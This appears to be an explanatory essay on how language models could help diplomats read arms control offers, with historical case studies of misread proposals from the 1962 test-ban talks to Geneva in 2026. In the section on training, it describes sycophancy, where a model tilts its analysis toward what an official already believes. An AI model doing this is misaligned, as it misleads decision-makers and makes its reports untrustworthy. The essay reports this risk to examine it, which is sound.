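# Using language models to interpret an adversary's proposals in arms control talks

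## Reading an adversary's offer, and what a language model would do

Arms control is diplomacy in which states agree to limit the weapons they could use against each other. The limits can cover how many weapons they hold, of what types, and where they keep them, and the states also agree on how each side may check on the other. An arms control proposal sets out the limits a state would accept and what it wants in return. It may be a draft treaty article, a paper passed between diplomats, or a line in a leader's speech. The receiving government has to work out what the text commits the other side to, what it leaves out, and whether the other side means it. Governments have misread such offers in the past. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now translate an offer, summarize it, compare it with thousands of older documents and produce an opinion on it within minutes,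 but it is much less clear how far a government should rely on the result.

Here, "the counterpart" means the state that makes the offer, and "the principal" means the leader or official who decides how to answer it. "The assistant" means the language model that the principal's delegation uses to interpret the counterpart's offers, along with any documents and search tools attached to it.

### Who reads a proposal

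Several groups of specialists study an offer before the principal answers it. Interpreters and translators establish what the words mean in the principal's language, and whether any term has a settled meaning from an earlier treaty. Lawyers ask what the text would oblige the counterpart to do, from what date, and how the counterpart could get out of it. Technical experts work out which missiles the wording covers, and whether satellites or inspectors could detect a violation. Intelligence analysts compare the offer with what the counterpart is building, moving and saying elsewhere, and try to explain why it came now. The principal receives a summary of this work, often only a page or two long, and decides whether to accept the offer, probe it, make a counter-offer or let the matter drop.

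Small foreign services cannot staff all of these roles. In *Diplomacy in the AI Era*, a master's thesis on United Nations negotiations, Foloppe (2025) defines a small Geneva mission as one with five or fewer diplomats. He describes such missions as unable to process everything they receive or pick out what matters. Foloppe also notes that diplomats gauge each other's flexibility in informal meetings before the formal talks, while legal experts often join at the drafting stage. An early, informal offer may therefore reach the principal before a lawyer has reviewed it.

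### Arms control in late 2026

Adversaries currently have few formal talks in which to make offers. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to a paper on nuclear risk from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also ended without consensus, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep respecting New START's central limits while the two sides worked out a new framework. Donald Trump turned this down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and the American secretary of state called instead for a "new era" of arms control that includes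 China. No negotiations with Russia or China have followed.

The nearest thing to an opening for talks came on November 19, 2026, when the Chinese, Russian and American presidents met in Shenzhen. In one sentence of their joint text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised that the three countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation. The sentence gives no date or format and mentions no limits on weapons. The next day, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov told reporters that the summit could become a starting point but that there were no grounds for saying formal talks would begin soon (Sputnik's Chinese service, *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启*, 2026). An analyst quoted in Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (2026) saw the text as a success for Beijing because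 China had avoided committing to a three-way nuclear negotiation.

What the leaders left out also matters. A week before the summit, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that negotiators were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict artificial intelligence in nuclear arsenals. The declaration does not mention AI. The talks may have failed, they may be continuing in private, or the report may have overstated them, and the text alone is not enough to tell which. A government that has only the communiqué can't ask the other side what "dialogue" covers, as a delegation in session could, so it has to find another channel or guess.

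### An invented offer

Real offers come with politics attached, so an invented one is more convenient for following the reading step by step. Suppose the counterpart sends this:

> For the duration of the talks, and given corresponding restraint, we will not deploy new intermediate-range missiles in the western region, and are ready to consider up to three visits a year at agreed places.

The offer sounds like a freeze with inspections. The table pairs a hopeful reading of each phrase with something the counterpart could do while still claiming to have kept its word.

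| Words in the offer | A hopeful reading | What the counterpart could still do |
|---|---|---|
| "For the duration of the talks" | The pledge holds until there is a treaty | Walk out of the talks and deploy the next day |
| "given corresponding restraint" | Both sides hold back the same kind of missile | Decide that an ally's air defences or a military exercise broke the condition |
| "deploy" | No new missiles of this kind | Build them, test them and keep them in a depot |
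| "western region" | Anywhere from which the missiles could reach the principal's territory | Station launchers just beyond the region's boundary, still within range |
| "ready to consider" | Will accept | Consider the idea and refuse |
| "visits" | Inspections | Lead a guided tour on a day of its own choosing |

The words "deploy" and "visits" matter most here. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned possessing, producing and flight-testing intermediate-range missiles, so a pledge merely not to deploy them covers far less. New START gave each side the right to as many as eighteen inspections a year at short notice, whereas a visit might happen only at the host's invitation. "Agreed places" gives the host a veto over each location, and "up to three" could mean none.

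"New" might mean new types of missile, or any missile beyond those already in place. It is also unclear whether "given corresponding restraint" applies only to the missiles or to the visits too. "Will not" is a stronger commitment, though a conditional one, than "ready to consider", which promises only a discussion.

None of this shows bad faith. A sincere government might write just as vaguely in a first offer to keep its generals' support or to save concessions for later bargaining. It may not have decided on its terms yet.

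### How the assistant produces an answer

The Belfer Center's *AI for Diplomats*, a primer for foreign-service staff, describes how developers train a language model in three stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions of words and learns to predict the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Each wrong guess slightly changes the numbers inside the model, and over a great many changes it picks up grammar, facts and styles of argument. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on many examples of good answers to the kinds of request it will get. Finally, people judge different answers to the same question, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer.

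This last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it shifts its answers towards what the user believes or wants, beyond what the evidence warrants. Human judges tend to reward answers that agree with them, and it is easier to notice that an answer is agreeable than to check whether it is right. Training can therefore strengthen agreement along with accuracy. Researchers have measured sycophancy in a range of models. It matters a good deal in diplomacy, because an official who types "explain why this offer is a stalling tactic" has shown the assistant which answer they want, and the assistant may lean towards that answer even if the evidence for it is weak.

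The word "prompt" usually means what the user types, but the model also receives standing instructions from the developer and the ministry, the earlier messages in the conversation, and any documents the software has fetched. The model has no memory between messages, as the Belfer Center primer explains, so the software resends the earlier conversation each time.

In retrieval, a search program finds the passages in a collection that best match the question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Arms control depends on retrieval more than most work does because the negotiating record, meaning the drafts, statements, cables and notes that show what each side has said before, is largely secret. A model trained on public text will not have learned it. If the counterpart defined "western region" in a meeting eight years ago and the search misses the cable that recorded it, the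 model will still produce a fluent answer, which may not show that anything is missing.

### Four jobs

Reading the offer with an assistant comes down to translating it, summarising it, comparing it with the record and judging whether it is serious.

For translation, the delegation gives the assistant the counterpart's original text, ideally with earlier translations and glossaries from past treaties. The assistant returns a draft in the principal's language. A useful draft would also include notes, such as one explaining that the verb translated as "deploy" meant "hand over to combat units" in an earlier agreement.

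A summary condenses the translated offer and any accompanying material, such as a long annex or an hour of speech, into a paragraph that the principal will actually read. The summary "Counterpart offers missile freeze in the west and three inspections a year" is short and readable, but it is wrong in at least four ways.

To compare an offer with earlier positions, a language model needs the offer and the negotiating record, with retrieval to pick out the relevant parts. It then lists what the counterpart has added, dropped or reworded, with the document behind each item. The Arms Control Association did this by hand for the Shenzhen declaration. In 2022 the same three countries, with France and Britain, had also declared that a nuclear war must never be fought, but they had added that they wanted progress towards a world without nuclear weapons. The 2026 text has no such passage. Two short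 public statements are easy to compare, but a ministry's own files are harder because there are so many of them. American diplomats produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, according to *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, a case study from the federal Technology Modernization Fund.

To judge whether an offer is serious, the assistant needs all of this material as well as intelligence about the counterpart's factories, forces and internal politics. The delegation asks something like "how likely are they to keep this promise?" and gets back an argument, possibly with a probability. This judgement is harder to check than a translation, which a translator can compare with the original the same afternoon. The delegation may not find out for years whether the judgement was right, and may never find out if the principal rejects the offer.

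### How far an offer should change the principal's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to keep this last judgement honest. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds beforehand come from the prior, the probability the principal gave to the claim before seeing the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Writing *S* for "the counterpart intends to keep its word" and *E* for the evidence:

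P(S | E) / P(not S | E) = [P(S) / P(not S)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | not S)]

Here is an example with made-up numbers. The principal thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the counterpart is sincere, which is odds of 1 to 4. A sincere counterpart would have sent this offer with probability 0.9, and an insincere one, hoping to gain time or look reasonable, with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.375. The offer is therefore rather weak evidence of sincerity, raising its probability from 20 to about 27 percent.

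Now suppose the counterpart also pulls existing launchers back from the border and lets foreign observers watch. Given that it has already made the offer, a sincere state might do this with probability 0.3 and an insincere one with probability 0.03. This ratio of 10 raises the odds of sincerity to 3.75, and the probability to about 79 percent.

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct downside for the speaker, whether or not it is sincere. A costly signal is an act or concession that helps distinguish sincere parties from insincere ones because it would hurt an insincere party more.

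Much of the invented offer seems to concede nothing, but the text alone can't confirm this. A promise not to deploy new missiles gives up nothing if the counterpart has none ready, but it is a real concession if finished missiles are sitting in a depot and the counterpart's generals want them in the field. The assistant can't tell which is true from the wording, however skilled it is with language, so it also needs the intelligence reports.

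The rule also shows where sycophancy would do damage. The principal supplies the prior, and the assistant should help estimate the likelihood ratio. If the assistant shifts its estimate towards what the principal already thinks, the principal counts the same opinion twice.

### What foreign ministries are known to do

The best-documented case is the U.S. State Department's chat tool, StateChat. It has reached 62,000 employees, according to the Technology Modernization Fund, which paid for part of it and has an interest in its success. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that in a 2025 staff survey with 2,706 usable responses, 90 percent of regular users said the tool saved them time. Time saved is a fair measure of its usefulness for drafting, but not of whether it interprets foreign texts correctly. Few evaluations of any model test that on diplomatic offers.

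Parts of the four jobs appear in the department's routine work. Machine-learning tools draft translations, which human translators always review, according to the Belfer Center primer. The U.S. Department of State's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026) describes a project that digitised, translated and extracted data from more than 115,000 documents, though its purpose was to keep track of leases and other accounts. In a slide deck on declassification, the U.S. Department of State (2024) reported that AI had reviewed 450,000 old cables, with people checking those for which the model's confidence was low. Cables are the right kind of document for a negotiating record, but deciding whether one can be released is much simpler than deciding whether it contradicts a new offer.

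Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's envoy for investment and economic cooperation, said in November 2026 that AI helps in preparing for negotiations. He said one can ask it what a diplomatic agreement might look like, and then how to make the text better reflect Russia's position. АПН, the Russian news site that carried the remarks, added that it was unclear whether he meant a Russian model, since he had recently spoken of his conversations with Grok, an American one (*Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах*, 2026). Dmitriev was talking about drafting his own side's text and did not mention arms control.

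Other tools are still at the proposal stage. Slunkin (2025), in *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, urged the State Department to build negotiation modelling and predictive dashboards. In February 2026 the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, presented MOVE 37, a project to develop AI tools for negotiators, including dashboards that track each party's position. One of its researchers, Charlie Posniak, said that handling parties who deliberately misrepresent their positions is an open technical problem, according to Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026). Dealing with such misrepresentation is most of the work in arms control.

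There is no known public account of a delegation using a language model to read an offer in arms control talks. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since a delegation that did so would have good reason to keep it secret. StateChat, the US State Department's chatbot, is approved only for sensitive but unclassified material, according to ExecutiveGov. The most important papers in such talks are usually classified.

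## How arms control offers have been misread

There is no public record of a language model interpreting an adversary's offer, so the evidence on what can go wrong comes from people who have done this work. They have attached the wrong number to an offer, left the decisive word undefined, mistaken a warning for an agreement and drawn alarming conclusions from an ordinary stock of reactor fuel. They have also trusted a promise that the other side was preparing to break. Most of the surviving documents are American, so evidence of the other side's interpretation tends to be second-hand.

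### The test ban, 1962–63

In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions from far away but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so Washington wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor. Moscow thought the inspectors would be spies. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, discussed the problem in New York that autumn with Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister. On December 19 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy accepting a few inspections a year, believing this met an American offer. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that there seemed to be a misunderstanding. He wrote that Khrushchev apparently thought Dean had mentioned a number between two and four, but that the only number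 Dean had mentioned was between eight and ten.

The State Department cable *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11* gives the official American account, in a statement that William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, made to the disarmament conference in 1963. Foster said that on October 30 Dean told Kuznetsov the United States had in mind "a small number of on-site inspections", without giving a figure, and that on November 7 Dean specified eight to ten.

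Whether a number of inspections sounds "small" depends on the listener's starting position. The Americans had been asking for twelve to twenty a year, based on a formula of one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists estimated at most 60 such tremors, which gives twelve inspections, and the American ceiling of 100 gives twenty. Compared with those figures, eight to ten is small. The Soviet Union had maintained that it did not need to accept any inspections, and the only figure it had ever suggested was two or three, so a Soviet diplomat who heard "small" could reasonably have thought of that figure.

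Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, denied ever suggesting three inspections and insisted that "there can't possibly be any misunderstanding about this". The same letter shows how one might have arisen. Throughout the November conversation, Kuznetsov pressed for two or three inspections and Dean answered that the American figure was nearer to eight or ten. Dean also suggested dividing the Soviet Union into regions with and without earthquakes, and in Foster's version he added that the quiet regions might need "only very few inspections". A note-taker could easily have attributed a number to the wrong speaker, though these papers contain no Soviet note that proves it.

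Dean wrote the letter for use at the conference, after the quarrel had started, so he had reason to be firm. The two American accounts also disagree. Dean remembered Kuznetsov proposing two or three inspections by invitation, whereas Foster said that Kuznetsov had ruled out inspections altogether at both meetings. The best evidence for Dean is that, according to the State Department, a Soviet diplomat named Timerbaev went to Dean's aide after the November meeting to check the numbers and repeated them back as eight to ten.

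But Moscow may have had a second source. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between the leaders, heard from a Soviet official that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had also said two or three inspections would be enough. Rusk recorded this in *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, along with the official's remark that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy rejected that number.

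Each government now believed that it had moved and the other had not. Khrushchev told Kennedy in January that two or three inspections were "a serious step in your direction". Kennedy had already written that he had hoped for some Soviet movement to match the American drop from twelve, and to him two or three was simply an old Soviet figure coming round again. Khrushchev had also paid for his offer at home. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Norman Cousins* (1986), Cousins recalled Khrushchev describing how he had talked the Communist Party's Central Committee into giving the Americans their three inspections, only for the Americans to ask for more. (Cousins remembered the new demand as six. The documents from the time have eight to ten.)

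Even if both sides had named the same number of inspections, they would have meant different things by it. Dean wanted inspections that the Soviet Union could not refuse, while Kuznetsov was talking about inspections by invitation. Khrushchev's letter implied that inspectors could visit only earthquake zones, and Kennedy objected that a tremor where earthquakes are rare would be the most suspicious kind. The invented offer of "up to three visits a year at agreed places" also leaves unclear whether a visit can be refused and where inspectors can go.

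In the spring of 1963, Cousins persuaded Khrushchev to stop arguing about who had said what and begin again. On August 5, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground (National Security Archive, 2003). It's hard to say how much the mix-up over numbers contributed to the omission of underground tests. Cousins thought Congress wouldn't let Kennedy go further than a partial ban.

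### "Laboratory" at Reykjavik, 1986

On the last afternoon of their summit in Iceland, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev told each other they could eliminate all nuclear weapons. They failed to agree on this because of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop defences, some of them based in space, against ballistic missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted such defences, and the two governments disagreed about how much testing it allowed.

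The State Department's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986) gives both sides' drafts. Gorbachev's draft would have banned testing any space-based part of a missile defence in space for ten years, "except research and testing conducted in laboratories". The Soviet record, held by the National Security Archive, has almost the same wording, so an interpreter's error doesn't seem to have caused the dispute. Reagan's draft allowed any research, development and testing that the ABM Treaty permitted, which would have left each side with its own interpretation of the treaty.

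Gorbachev's clause is oddly worded. It forbids tests in space except in laboratories, though most laboratories are on the ground, and it doesn't address outdoor tests on the ground, such as at a range in New Mexico. His spoken position was much stricter. He said that research and testing could go on in laboratories "but not elsewhere". Later he offered to add the word "experimental", to cover mockups, prototypes and samples, while still insisting on laboratories. Near the end he said that he would sign in two minutes if they could agree to ban research in space. A ban on work in space is very different from a requirement to keep all work in laboratories, and would have left SDI a good deal of room.

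According to the American record, nobody asked what counted as a laboratory. Reagan assumed it meant indoors, replied that testing eventually has to move outdoors, and refused. He complained that they were about to fail over one word and asked Gorbachev to suggest another. Gorbachev answered that it was a matter of principle, and the meeting ended.

Earlier in the same session, Gorbachev had cleared up a similar misunderstanding by asking why the American draft covered "strategic offensive arms" in the first five years but only "offensive ballistic missiles" in the next five, which would have left out bombers. Reagan said he had received a message that the Soviets cared mainly about ballistic missiles. Gorbachev denied that this was their main concern, and within a few minutes the two were discussing the whole arsenal.

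Soviet officials began to suggest a looser meaning of "laboratory" almost at once. The CIA's *Soviet Statements on SDI Since Reykjavik* (1986) collected their remarks from the following weeks. Roald Sagdeyev, the director of the Soviet Space Research Institute, told reporters that some tests could take place in space, because scientists regard manned space stations as orbiting laboratories. Georgiy Arbatov, who ran the institute that studied the United States, said the two sides could clarify the term and agree on it. Viktor Karpov, the chief Soviet arms negotiator, said Moscow would accept the stricter of two American interpretations of the ABM Treaty. That interpretation barred testing prototypes of weapons or their components in space but did not confine all work to a building.

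By 1987 Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet scientist who advised Gorbachev, was proposing to replace the word "laboratory" with a limit on the brightness of lasers. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him making this suggestion to the American negotiator Paul Nitze and calling the laboratory question the principal obstacle at Reykjavik. Anyone could test a laser below the limit, while a brighter one could be tested outside a laboratory on the ground but not in space. According to *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's formula by October 30, 1986, too late for a deal.

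The Americans had some reason to read "laboratory" strictly. Nitze remembered the Soviet foreign minister implying that the ban would cover everything outside a laboratory's walls, and Gorbachev kept repeating the word. The CIA thought later Soviet remarks seemed to imply some flexibility on testing, and that Moscow might be about to probe the American position. Moscow may have meant the term flexibly all along, or it may have loosened it after the summit failed. In either case, the record supports the view that both sides made a mistake by letting the talks collapse over a term neither had defined.

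Bad technical information made the word "laboratory" matter more than it should have at Reykjavik. Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, writes in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that Gorbachev's military advisers had told him the United States was years ahead and must not test outside laboratories. Velikhov recalled that Soviet negotiators and military experts expected American weapons in space by 1990. Yonas thought the programme had few if any technical accomplishments at the time. The two countries signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987 and one on long-range weapons in 1991, but neither came close to what the leaders had discussed at Reykjavik.

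### The Leap Day deal, 2012

In February 2012, the United States and North Korea held two days of talks in Beijing. The following week, on February 29, they published separate statements of what North Korea had promised, with no joint text. North Korea would suspend nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and uranium enrichment at its Yongbyon site and let inspectors back in, and the United States would send food.

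The American statement covered all nuclear activities at Yongbyon, but North Korea promised to stop only uranium enrichment there. Its statement did not mention the reactor that could give it plutonium, and the whole pledge applied only "while productive dialogues continue". Reporters noticed some of these differences within a day. When they asked Victoria Nuland, the State Department's spokesperson, she did not have the North Korean statement in front of her. "We don't see any difference," she said, apart from the reactor, which she called settled. The exchange appears in *Rockets and the Leap Day Deal* (2012), a post by the nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis on the blog Arms Control Wonk.

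The two statements used the same phrase about missiles, though, and the deal broke down over that promise. In mid-March North Korea announced that it would put a satellite into orbit. Satellite rockets use much the same technology as long-range missiles, so the American government regarded the launch as a violation. North Korea had long maintained that a satellite launch is not a missile launch.

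Comparing the two statements would therefore have revealed several problems but not the fatal one, which a reader needed older documents to see. In Arms Control Wonk's *Long Range Missiles Of Any Kind* (2012), Lewis found that the written version, from 2000, of North Korea's 1999–2003 moratorium covered long-range missile launches "of any kind", a phrase missing in 2012. Ford (2012), in *Unpacking the U.S.-DPRK Leap Day "Agreement"*, pointed to a 2009 UN Security Council resolution prohibiting "any launch using ballistic missile technology". The Obama administration had drafted that resolution, so it knew how to close the gap. Ford also listed public signs that a launch was coming. North Korea had a new launch site nearly ready by early 2011, and in November of that year its news agency defended the country's right to launch satellites.

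Nuland replied that American officials had told the North Koreans "unequivocally" that any satellite launch would be a deal-breaker. North Korea said it had made equally clear, in three rounds of talks, that satellites were not included. Both statements may well be true, since, as Lewis wrote in the first of those posts, telling the North Koreans something is different from getting them to agree to it.

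Lewis supposed at the time that overconfident officials had failed to notice the missing words. According to a later account, 38 North's *The Leap Day Deal*, they did notice. The American negotiators tried several formulas and even offered a confidential minute that neither side would publish. The North Koreans refused these and would only acknowledge the American position that a launch would end the agreement. Washington went ahead anyway. It also preferred separate statements because it expected a single text to lead to endless haggling over words. 38 North doesn't name its sources, but its account explains the gap better than carelessness does, given how many people in Washington knew the old wording.

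One official described the result as a gentleman's agreement, meant to test whether North Korea was sincere. It was a poor test because North Korea could launch a satellite whether it intended to cheat or to keep its word as it understood it. North Korea launched the rocket in April, and the deal collapsed.

### Geneva, February 2026

The most recent case is also the least documented. On February 26, 2026, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, presented a nuclear proposal to two American envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, in Geneva, with Oman mediating. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The proposal is not public. *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026) is the fullest criticism of how the envoys read it. Kelsey Davenport directs nonproliferation policy at the Arms Control Association, which has not seen the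 proposal. She relied on officials' descriptions of it and on recordings and transcripts of Witkoff's subsequent briefings to reporters.

Under the proposal officials described to Davenport, Iran would stop enriching uranium for several years, then resume on a scale that matched the needs of research reactors, most of which it had not yet built. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains less than one percent of it, and a weapon typically about 90 percent. Iran wanted to enrich to as much as 20 percent, using up to 30 cascades (linked groups) of advanced centrifuges. It promised to accept broad international inspection and not to stockpile enriched uranium gas. Araghchi later said that Iran had also offered to dilute its existing uranium enriched to 60 percent.

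Other reports don't quite match this. *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026) listed Iranian proposals to reduce enrichment to 1.5 percent, pause it, or enrich through a consortium with Arab states. These may have been alternatives, or ideas from different stages of the talks.

Witkoff based his reading on the Tehran Research Reactor, a small reactor for making medical isotopes that the United States supplied in the 1960s. He told reporters that Iran had stockpiled seven or eight years' worth of fuel there, that this was "subterfuge", and that the only other use for the fuel was to bring it towards weapons grade. He concluded that a proposal to enrich uranium for such reactors was a pretext.

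The figure of seven or eight years was about right. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had reported in May 2025 that Iran held 45.5 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent in finished fuel, and the reactor uses 5 to 7 kilograms a year, so the supply would last between six and a half and nine years. But Iran was hardly hiding the stockpile, since the IAEA had published its size. The stockpile was also too small for a bomb, because it contained only 9.1 kilograms of uranium-235. The amount usually counted as enough for one bomb, 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, contains 22.5 kilograms. Iran would also have had to turn the solid fuel back into gas before enriching it further, and Israel had destroyed the plant for doing so in June 2025. Davenport notes that Iran had trouble buying reactor fuel in the past, which would be an ordinary reason to keep some in reserve.

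Once Witkoff had decided that Iran was lying about the reactor, other events seemed to confirm it. When Iran refused his offer of free fuel for life, he took this as proof that it only wanted to enrich uranium. Iran has long claimed a right to enrich, and Davenport thinks an experienced diplomat would have expected the refusal. The envoys had also agreed to leave missiles and armed allies to talks between Iran and its neighbours. When no such talks had taken place three weeks later, one American official called it "a big tell", according to Diplomatic's *Was diplomacy with Iran really doomed to fail?*, a newsletter article that draws on the same briefings.

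That article also describes a remark that Witkoff took as a threat and a Gulf diplomat involved in the talks took as an offer. Witkoff said that at an earlier meeting the Iranians had told him "with no shame" that they had 460 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent and knew it could make eleven bombs. The diplomat called this inaccurate and said Araghchi was explaining that all of the material could go away if there was a deal.

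The American side had a case, however, and part of it didn't depend on the reactor. Andrea Stricker, a nonproliferation specialist quoted in FDD's *Negotiations Between U.S. and Iran Fail To Yield Conclusive Result* (2026), argued that enriching to 20 percent takes 90 percent of the effort of reaching weapons grade, and that Iran could easily import its medical isotopes. The 2015 nuclear deal had allowed only 3.67 percent. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that 20 percent "is a lot of enrichment" and that negotiators had been assuming zero or very limited enrichment. Iran's promise not to accumulate enriched gas would have reduced the danger only if inspectors could detect a breach quickly, and the two sides don't seem to have discussed inspection in detail.

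Davenport concedes much of this. She thinks the reactor plan was probably too ambitious and the limits too loose to be an effective barrier to a weapon. It was also unclear in what order Iran would carry out the steps. But she objects that the envoys dismissed, for a bad reason, an opening offer that showed some flexibility. The envoys' own account was less dismissive than the White House's. Diplomatic quotes a senior official who said they had told Donald Trump they could "probably" get a deal somewhat better than the 2015 one, but that it would take months and the Iranians were playing games.

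The misreading may not have changed the outcome. Davenport believes Trump had probably decided on war by the time the Geneva round ended, and that little short of Iranian capitulation would have stopped it. If so, the envoys' mistakes about the reactor did more to justify the decision than to cause it.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Sometimes the mistake is too much trust. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, three years after Richard Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme, and the Soviet Union joined it. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types or amounts that have no protective or other peaceful purpose. The convention has no inspectors. A member who suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

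The Soviet government was expanding its own programme around the time the convention came into force in 1975. Much of the work took place in a network called Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian drug and vaccine organisation and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments found the Soviet promise believable partly because they thought they understood the motive behind it. Germ weapons are slow and unpredictable, and a country with thousands of nuclear warheads did not appear to need them. American officials had given up their own for similar reasons and assumed that Moscow would see things the same way.

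In the spring of 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The next year, the US government asked publicly whether an accident at a weapons plant was to blame. Soviet officials said that people had eaten contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible for most of a decade. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. A team led by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier leaned towards the Soviet explanation, then went to Sverdlovsk and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory on the day the anthrax was released.

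The Soviets also misread the Americans. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat who emigrated to the United States, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly running a similar program.

The promise was broad and fairly clear, so closer attention to its wording would not have helped. A cheat risked almost nothing by signing, because no one would come to look. States that meant to comply and states that meant to carry on in secret were therefore about equally likely to sign. In the terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio was close to 1, and Soviet membership should have left other governments believing roughly what they had believed before.

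### Which errors better reading could have caught

The mistakes in these cases fall into five kinds, though Geneva and the Leap Day deal each involve two.

| Error | Where it happened | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Test ban | The Soviet delegation's check of November 7, set beside Khrushchev's letter |
| Unclear scope of a term | "Laboratory" at Reykjavik, "missile" in the Leap Day deal | A request for a definition, or the wording of earlier texts |
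| Silence taken as consent | Leap Day deal | A search for any sentence in which North Korea accepted the American view |
| Technical ignorance | Geneva | The IAEA's public reports on the reactor |
| Wrong idea of the other side's motive | Geneva, Biological Weapons Convention | Evidence from outside the text |

The mistakes about the number and the reactor fuel look like the easiest to catch. If the American account is right, Timerbaev had heard "eight to ten" and checked it six weeks before Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy. Anyone in Moscow who compared the diplomat's report with the draft letter would then have found a contradiction worth checking. The IAEA's figures were public nine months before the Geneva talks. In both cases, a competent junior official could have found the document and compared it with the claim in an afternoon.

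Better reading would have helped the Leap Day deal less than it first appears because, if 38 North is correct, the negotiators already knew that the words "of any kind" were missing. They had asked for the words without getting them, and their government decided that an acknowledged warning was good enough. A careful comparison with the record should find the omission, and a reader who found it in February 2012 would have been right to raise the alarm, but the report would have gone to people who had already accepted the omission.

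At Reykjavik, a careful reader could have shown that the laboratory clause had at least two meanings, one of which Reagan might have accepted. The text could not show which one Gorbachev would settle for, so someone had to ask him, though he may not have known himself that afternoon.

Motive is the hardest to judge because governments get it wrong in both directions. The envoys at Geneva treated an ordinary fuel reserve as evidence of bad faith, and Western governments in the 1970s treated a signature as evidence of good faith. A rule such as "be more trusting" or "be more suspicious" would have corrected one of these errors and made the other worse. People also tend towards suspicion in general. In experiments, they rate a proposal lower because an adversary made it, an effect psychologists call reactive devaluation. The evidence that finally settled the Soviet case came from a defector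 and a map of where people had been standing when the wind blew, not from any document the Soviet Union had sent.

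## Translation and cultural framing errors

The Reykjavik talks failed over the word "laboratory", even though the interpreters seem to have done their work well. Sometimes the translation itself is wrong. In March 2009 Hillary Clinton, then the American secretary of state, gave the Russian foreign minister a button to mark a "reset" in relations, but the Russian word on it meant "overload". He noticed the error at once, as any Russian speaker would.

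A cultural framing error is harder to notice than a translation error because it can occur even when the translation is perfect. The reader understands each word through the concepts and assumptions of their own side, and so gives the sentence a meaning the writer didn't intend. Language models are now unlikely to confuse "reset" with "overload", but it is much less clear that they catch framing errors.

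### How a model translates an offer

Suppose the counterpart writes in Russian, and its first promise is *ne budem razmeshchat novye rakety srednei dalnosti v zapadnom regione*. The assistant processes the whole sentence, then produces the English one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually a likely one. That token becomes part of the input for the rest of the translation, so later words tend to fit it.

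Russian officials use the verb *razmeshchat* for deploying missiles, but its basic meaning is to place something or find room for it, as a hotel does with guests. A translator could defend either "deploy" or "place", and the choice changes what the parties would be obliged to do.

| English version | New missiles crated in a western depot | New missiles with a combat unit in the west |
|---|---|---|
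| "We will not deploy new intermediate-range missiles in the western region" | Arguably allowed | Forbidden |
| "We will not place new intermediate-range missiles in the western region" | Forbidden | Forbidden |

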